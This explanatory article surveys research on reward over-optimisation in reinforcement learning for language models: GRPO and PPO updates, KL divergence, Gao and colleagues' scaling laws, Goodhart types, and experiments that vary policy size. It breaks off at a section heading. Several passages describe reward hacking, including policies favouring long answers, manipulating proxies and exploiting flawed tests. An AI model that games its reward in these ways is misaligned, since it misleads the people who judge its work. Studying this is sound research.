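# Does reinforcement learning on language models hit the same limits in small models as in large ones?

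## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers to questions and adjusting the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned from a large body of text. The gains eventually end. The score stops rising in some runs, and in others it keeps rising while the answers get worse.

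In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They reported that answer length and reward rose together, and wrote that careful ordering of the training data can overcome the "previously documented scalability limitations of RL in smaller models". As evidence for these limitations, they cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which is about training too hard on an imperfect score and mostly varied the size of the model that gives the score. Whether small models face a limit of their own, and whether it is the one in the 2022 paper, depends on which model is small and on what "limit" means.

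### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. In each training step, the policy writes several answers to each question in a batch. It picks tokens (words or pieces of words) at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Each answer then receives a number, the reward. The algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of higher-reward answers more likely and those of lower-reward answers less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy.

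*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 512 sampled answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the policy's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, usually averaged over many samples per question. The answers grew longer during training, and the cap on their length was eventually 65,536 tokens. Written reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens before the final answer is called *long chain of thought*.

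In that run, a program computed the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the policy's code against test cases. It added a second reward for correct formatting. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*. It checks only the result, not the reasoning, and can be no more accurate than its answer key. Wen and colleagues inspected by hand the questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved and found that over half had reference answers that were wrong or that a program could not check.

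Many tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no answer key. For these, developers usually train a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. Its score is a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. The *gold reward* represents the real aim, and researchers use it to measure the policy but not to train it. *Over-optimisation* is training on the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising and begins to fall. *Reward hacking*, a related term, means earning a high proxy reward with answers that fail the task. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training examples, it may learn to reward length itself, and training then favours long answers well beyond the point where length helps.

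DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models in its reasoning training for this reason. A later stage used them to improve general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

### From scores to an update

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a second network, the value model, had predicted, and clips the update to discourage large changes in any token's probability. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, keeps the clipping but judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. The result of that comparison is the answer's *advantage*:

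$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.75, so the variance is 0.75 / 4 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including the sensible steps in a solution that went wrong at the end.

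Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that if all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A policy with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all of 16 attempts about 85% of the time, while one with a 20% chance will do so less than 3% of the time. So a small model can learn slowly from hard questions even though nothing is wrong with the reward, and easier questions might speed it up.

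GRPO does not require a verifiable reward, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with scores from a learned reward model. The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of reward, and a result from one combination may not carry over to another.

### How far the policy has moved

The usual measure of how much training has changed a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from its starting point:

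$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$, where $\pi$ gives the trained policy's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the original ones. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, A and B, and training takes the policy from giving them equally often to giving A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the policy had given A only 1% of the time at first, the divergence would be 3.8 nats. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare answer common than when it makes a common answer more common.

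Real policies have an enormous number of possible answers, so they can move far from where they started. In *best-of-n* sampling, for example, the policy writes *n* answers and only the one with the highest reward-model score is kept, with no training. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, best-of-1,000 is about 6 nats from the original policy. They warn against comparing methods by this number, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for a similar gain. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the policy improved.

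Many recipes also use KL divergence as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the quantity that training maximises to keep the policy near a reference model.

### Which model is the small one

A training run may involve several models, and a researcher can vary the size of each. These include the policy, the reward model and, if developers use *distillation*, a teacher. Distillation means training a small model to imitate answers written by a stronger one. For example, Wen and colleagues began reinforcement learning on the Light-R1 policy with a 14-billion-parameter model already distilled from a much larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They used no reward model because a rule supplied the reward.

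The policy and the reward model can differ in size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choosing the better of two drafts. They found that judges larger than the policy could still improve the result. If a small policy performs poorly in such an experiment, a small judge may be the cause. When an experiment shrinks both together, there is no way to tell which was responsible.

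### Three things called a limit

**Over-optimisation** occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward peaks and then falls. Both rewards have to be plotted against training steps or KL divergence, because the proxy curve alone would not reveal the fall. Raychev and colleagues saw this kind of gold curve in a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size that reasoned in writing before its verdict. The policy's gold rating reached 803 on an Elo scale (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess) and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

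The gold reward in these experiments is itself a stand-in for human preferences. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of story pairs held out from its training. Its accuracy is less certain on stories the policy writes late in a run, which may be quite unlike those on Reddit.

**The policy learns slowly.** Here the score keeps improving, but each improvement costs a lot of computation. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured this on mathematics problems for policies from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted the share of test problems that a policy gets wrong, $L$, to the compute spent on training it, $C$:

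$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N)$$

$N$ is the size of the policy. On a plot of errors against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, each policy traces a falling straight line. $E(N)$ sets the line's height and $k(N)$ its steepness, so a slow learner has a shallower line. Small differences in slope greatly change the compute needed. With invented values of $k$, halving the errors takes 32 times the compute at $k = 0.2$ and about 1,000 times at $k = 0.1$. A policy with $k = 0.1$ is still improving, but the training budget may well run out before the improvement is noticeable.

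**The policy levels off at a ceiling.** More compute then buys almost nothing, however long the run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate this from slow learning with an S-shaped curve for the pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the pass rate rises and then flattens at height $A$. Two policies that differ only in speed reach the same height with different amounts of compute, but if their ceilings differ, their curves flatten at different heights and a gap remains however much compute is added.

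A run that improves faster can have a lower ceiling. Suppose two runs both start at a pass rate of 20% with $B = 1$. Run X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its total gain at 1,000 GPU-hours. Run Y has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its total gain at 250. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. After 1,000 GPU-hours, Y leads by 44% to 40%. By 3,000, X leads by 50% to 48%, and it stays ahead. Khatri and colleagues found that some real training methods also looked better with a small amount of compute and worse with a large amount.

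A model's size does not necessarily determine its ceiling. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% without enlarging the model, by computing its final layer at higher numerical precision. When a small model stops improving, a flaw in the training method therefore remains a possible explanation until a better method has also failed.

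The two formulas also differ at the far end of the graph, where the S-curve levels off at a ceiling below a perfect score and the straight line of Tan and colleagues does not. The two can look much alike over a short stretch, so a run that stops early is poor evidence for either. Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the estimates unstable.

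### What counts as small

The same model can count as small in one paper and large in another. Wen and colleagues use "smaller models" for anything with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Raychev and colleagues' largest policy has 8 billion parameters, and the larger of the two policies that Gao and colleagues compare has 6 billion.

| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
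| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 billion in most experiments; 6 billion for comparison | Reward models of 3 million to 3 billion |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion | Match with the known answer |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion in most experiments; also a larger model | Verifiable reward |
| Wen and colleagues | 14 billion | Rule-based check, with an adjustment for length |

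"Small" has meant anything from under 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so a claim about small models can be tested only if it states the size of the policy and of any reward model.

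## How the size of the reward model limits training against a simulated human judge

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse, and how much further it can train against a larger one. They used a model as the judge because stopping training at intervals to have people rate the answers is expensive. It takes many ratings to establish which of two answers people prefer, and a curve of answer quality over training needs many such estimates.

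### A model in place of human judges

The judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built earlier at OpenAI for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its score was defined as the gold reward. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold reward always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% to measure accuracy and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues excluded two smaller ones from the analysis because they did little better than chance.

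The policy in the main experiment had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on answers written by people. The prompts were a broad mix of instructions. Gao and colleagues optimised the policy against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning using PPO, tracking the gold reward throughout. They shifted the scores so that the policy's average before optimisation was zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation.

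One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, whose gold reward was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the pattern is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

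### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, because the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. For best-of-n, the divergence doesn't need to be measured because it is given by the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

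The gold reward $R$ followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and have separate values for each method. The term in brackets is the average gain per unit of distance. In best-of-n it starts at $\alpha$ and falls linearly with $d$, so $\alpha$ measures how well optimisation works at first and $\beta$ measures how quickly it stops working. In reinforcement learning the term falls with the logarithm of $d$, which is slower at large distances.

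The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(The caption of the paper's plot of predicted maximum rewards has $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the location of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and so

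$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

At that distance the bracket equals $\alpha - \beta(\alpha/\beta - 1) = \beta$, so the height of the peak is $\beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$. A larger $\beta$ lowers the peak whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, because $\beta$ also appears in the exponent of $d_{\text{peak}}$, and its effect there outweighs its effect as a multiplier.

The values in this table are illustrative, with $\alpha = 1$ in both columns. They are not measurements.

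| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $e^{1.5}$ ≈ 4.5 | $e^{2.33}$ ≈ 10.3 |
| KL divergence at the peak | about 20 nats | about 106 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| KL divergence at which the gold reward is back to zero | about 148 nats | about 786 nats |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter lets the policy move about five times as far in KL divergence before the gold reward starts to fall, and raises the best attainable gold reward by about 70%. The last row comes from setting the bracket to zero, which gives $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. Beyond that point the policy is worse than before training, even though its proxy reward has risen throughout.

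OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning can usually move a model about 10 nats of KL divergence from its starting point before the true objective begins to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to move it that far.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula's predictions held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, so they could test only whether constants fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part. This formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the start of training. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated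 worse or needed an extra constant.

Best-of-n gains more reward per nat of KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but the curves do not show that it is the better method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher gold peak.

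### What a larger reward model changes

In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Only $\beta$ changed, falling smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. By the formulas above, a lower $\beta$ moves the peak outward and upward. In best-of-n, both constants varied smoothly with size, and $\beta$ again fell. A policy trained against a small reward model therefore reaches its peak sooner, and the peak is lower. All of these runs used the same policy.

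Raychev and colleagues have since repeated this kind of test with much larger reward models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with Online DPO, a method in which the policy writes two drafts, a judge picks one, and training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Larger judges generally led to better results, but not with every increase in size. With judges that gave only a verdict, the average gold rating of a run's five best checkpoints was 1467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 for 8 billion and 1630 for 14 billion. (The researchers fitted these ratings across all their runs together, so the ratings are not on the same scale as the 803 and 501 given earlier.) With judges that reasoned in writing first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one, 1488 to 1437.

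The number of comparisons used to train the reward model also matters. In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, which surprised Gao and colleagues because it contradicted some of their other internal results. They suspected the finding might be peculiar to this set-up.

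Training on new comparisons lowered the loss much more than repeating the same ones. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, the same amount of training as the four passes, brought it to 0.655.

A judge's accuracy on human-written stories evidently doesn't settle how useful it will be in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that size and data matter only through accuracy, so that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, but the results of Raychev and colleagues are evidence against this as a general rule. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories than their verdict-only judges at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the higher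 gold peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within the training of a single judge, a version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

### Stopping early and asking again

Developers often add a KL penalty to guard against over-optimisation. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, where its gold reward was about the same as that of a run without the penalty at the same divergence. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that its effect might depend heavily on the training settings.

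A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point can also end its improvement too soon. In one set of runs by Raychev and colleagues, with a verdict-only judge, reducing this penalty fifty-fold raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to about 1,120. It can be hard to tell from the final score whether a small policy is gaining little because its reward model is poor or because the penalty is strong.

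The other remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this should be worth. Suppose that a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, and that the distances simply add up. Each round then contributes $(d/k)\,(\alpha - \beta \ln (d/k))$, and the total is

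$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \ln k$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gold reward of 1.8. The policy could also be trained further, since each round would have its own peak, and $k$ rounds taken to their peaks would raise the gold reward $k$ times as much as one. The gold reward cannot keep rising indefinitely as rounds are added, and Gao and colleagues said the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough.

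Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human judge. Fresh feedback in each round clearly helped. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than roughly 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every setup they tried. The larger proxies again did better than the smaller ones.

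This is only a loose test of the formula. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and reset the policy to its starting point before each round, so the distances did not add up across rounds as the formula assumes. When they let the policy continue from where the last round had ended, which is closer to the assumption, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. A new reward model apparently does not undo the damage an old one has done to the policy.

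### Why the gold reward turns down

The rise and fall is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to interpret $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from ordinary error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will on average be less good than their height suggests. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat{X}$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is then

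$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, because half of the optimisation has gone into selecting errors that happen to raise the proxy reward. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, but more slowly, so this kind of error wastes effort without making the answers worse. Since the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

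Something else must account for the fall, and their candidate was *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes the answers outside the range where proxy and gold agree. The reward model learned from the untrained policy's answers, and late in training the policy no longer writes answers like those. A learned preference for long answers, for example, can fail in this way. On this reading, $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, and larger reward models fail less badly because their $\beta$ is lower.

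The argument for this is mostly by elimination, and it has a gap. The result about noise holds when the noise is normal or tightly bounded. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, the highest proxy rewards can go mainly to answers with enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that proxy and goal can then be negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that with heavy-tailed errors some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the untrained model, even under a KL penalty. So the gold reward could fall without the answers becoming unfamiliar. But the tails of existing reward models looked light when Kwa and colleagues measured them. That favours the extremal account, although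 they did not measure the 2022 models.

Gao and colleagues have become more cautious. The 2023 version of their paper keeps the interpretation of $\alpha$ but omits that of $\beta$. In an online discussion, they accepted that the boundaries between the types of Goodhart effect are "a bit blurry" outside one clean case of regressional Goodhart.

The single hump is easier to explain. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly general conditions, the average gold reward in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. They compare the fall to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the value most. With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer is more likely to be one the proxy has badly overrated. Their theorem does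 not apply to reinforcement learning, where the policy changes from step to step.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, another type in the classification, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. If so, formulas fitted to small policies would predict the behavior of large ones poorly.

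### How much a set of comparisons can pay for

The 2022 experiments gave a clean law for the size of the reward model but not for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The number of comparisons and the distance the policy is allowed to move both limit the gain from training, and the tighter limit applies. More comparisons do not help if the policy is not allowed to move, and moving it further than the comparisons justify does not improve the result.

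Their model treats alignment as picking from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the pool usable. The starting policy picks without any knowledge of the rewards. The exact upper bound on the average gain $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

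The first half of the proof, which concerns the budget, uses a standard inequality that limits how much a policy can raise the average of any quantity by moving $K$ nats. For normally distributed rewards, the inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and carry no information about any others, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are usable, and the policy can therefore do no better than to find the best of these. The largest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is where $\sqrt{\log M}$ comes from.

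Aouad and colleagues constructed a policy that nearly reaches the bound. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes no more than $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to $e^K$ of the usable ranked responses at random and answers with the highest-ranked. Picking the best of $s$ equally likely responses uses at most $\log s$ nats, so the policy stays within its budget of $K$ nats. Because only about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses are ranked, the logarithm is about half as large as in the upper bound, and for large budgets the two results differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. The same scaling holds with noisy labels if there are enough of them for the errors to average out.

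More data raises the upper bound only slowly. If every response is usable, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises it by 38%, from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The sensible divergence budget, which should grow as $\log(pM)$, rises from about 7 nats to about 14.

The bound holds however the comparisons are used, so it does not depend on the size of the reward model. A larger reward model may extract more information from a given set of comparisons, but they contain a limited amount. The theory also does not explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. In the constructed example, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so a larger budget can never lower the gold reward, and the curve flattens where a real one would fall. The fall must come from the ways a trained reward model differs from that ideal estimate.

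Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then found the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve by best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

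For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with exact labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for growth in proportion to $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve accounted for 95% to 99%. These results are strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with data.

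They distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, which accounted for 99.0% in the first case and fit marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. The two curves have nearly the same shape over the range tested because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. The fits also begin at 600 comparisons and show no jump at 2,000, so the threshold reported in 2022 may indeed have been specific to that set-up.

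The gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts whose distributions Aouad and colleagues plotted, though the law still fitted. They also did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled responses by proxy reward, which is an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the two methods gave almost the same fits. But a real training run can produce answers absent from the original sample, and a reward model is least reliable on such answers.

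### A simulated judge is not a person

In all of these experiments, a model supplies the gold reward, so over-optimisation means drifting away from outputs that the model scores highly. Its scores may differ from people's judgements in ways the experiments cannot detect, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Human raters can also be mistaken. In an earlier robotics experiment, they rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

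In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues added that a simulated judge gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the judge in size. If proxy and judge share a weakness, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers, a policy that exploits it will seem to be improving. Their largest proxy had the same architecture as the judge and half as many parameters. Some of the fall in $\beta$ may therefore occur because larger proxies resemble this particular judge more closely, and a reward model of the same size trained on human ratings might perform worse than the curve suggests.

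A small check by Raychev and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the choice of judge. Their gold judge clearly favoured the policies trained by verdict-only judges in the two settings they picked for the check. A different and much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from those settings and preferred those policies 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

### The test with two policy sizes

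The experiments so far vary the reward model or its data. Gao and colleagues also briefly compared two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, training both against a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less before reaching its peak. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise sooner, because a more capable policy should find the proxy's flaws faster. The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps, so it was not moving faster. One possible explanation they gave is that a larger policy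 is better at imitating the human-written answers it learned from first, which raises its starting point but gives it no special advantage in exploiting the proxy.

This is limited evidence against the idea that small policies over-optimise earlier or gain less from reinforcement learning. The smaller policy started lower and gained more, and the reward model limited both policies.

Gao and colleagues' result rests on only two policy sizes, which they acknowledged are not enough to show a trend. The larger policy was five times the size of the smaller one, whereas the largest reward model was 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Both policies are small as Wen and colleagues use the term. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless cited the result to support using a policy of 410 million parameters, about a third of the smaller size tested. Only later experiments varied policy size over a wider range.

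## Experiments that vary the size of the trained model under an imperfect reward

Later experiments compared policies from 70 million to 200 billion parameters, and their results conflict. Larger policies gained less in one study and over-optimised less in another. In a third study, policies of three sizes exploited a weak grader at about the same rate, and in a fourth, larger policies exploited flawed tests far more often. The results conflict partly because other things changed along with the policy's size, and probably also because the rewards had different kinds of error.

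### Larger policies gain less from the same reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their reward model was trained on pairs of answers for chat, and on solutions labelled right or wrong for mathematics and code. It scored the policy's answers without an answer key, so even in mathematics the reward was only an estimate of correctness.

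With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the smallest policy gained an average of 4.4 percentage points across the reasoning benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming), while the largest gained 1.9. Hou and colleagues report separate results for each benchmark only for the 9-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly before training and after PPO with four sampled answers per question. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

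| Benchmark | Before training | After, 9-billion reward model | After, 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

Gains on the first three benchmarks average 2.8 points with the smaller reward model and about 4.5 with the larger one, so a better reward model helped without any change to the policy. The MMLU score fell slightly. It fell by two points, to 69.4, with 16 sampled answers per question and the larger reward model. Training on a reward can evidently weaken abilities that the reward does not cover, although GRPO mostly avoided this.

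Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model keep reinforcement learning from scaling. A 32-billion-parameter reward model may well be inaccurate at scoring the outputs of a policy six times its size. But the size difference can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

The larger policies may also have had less room to improve. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average of 32% on the three reasoning benchmarks, so it got 68% wrong, and a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200-billion-parameter policy would have had to start with an average of 71%. That seems high for a 2024 model on these tests, so the number of remaining errors probably doesn't explain the whole difference in gains. Their difficulty may explain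 more of it, because the questions that a stronger model still gets wrong tend to be harder, and a reward model may be less reliable on them too.

Neither explanation requires over-optimisation, and the study could not have distinguished over-optimisation from a lack of headroom. Distinguishing a policy that peaked early and declined from one that never had much to gain would require a gold reward for each policy throughout training. Hou and colleagues did track the 9-billion-parameter policy's benchmark scores during training. On most reasoning tasks, the scores rose quickly and then levelled off, without falling, while the reward kept climbing. The smaller gain for larger policies also agrees with the 2022 comparison of two policy sizes.

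### When the reward model shrinks with the policy

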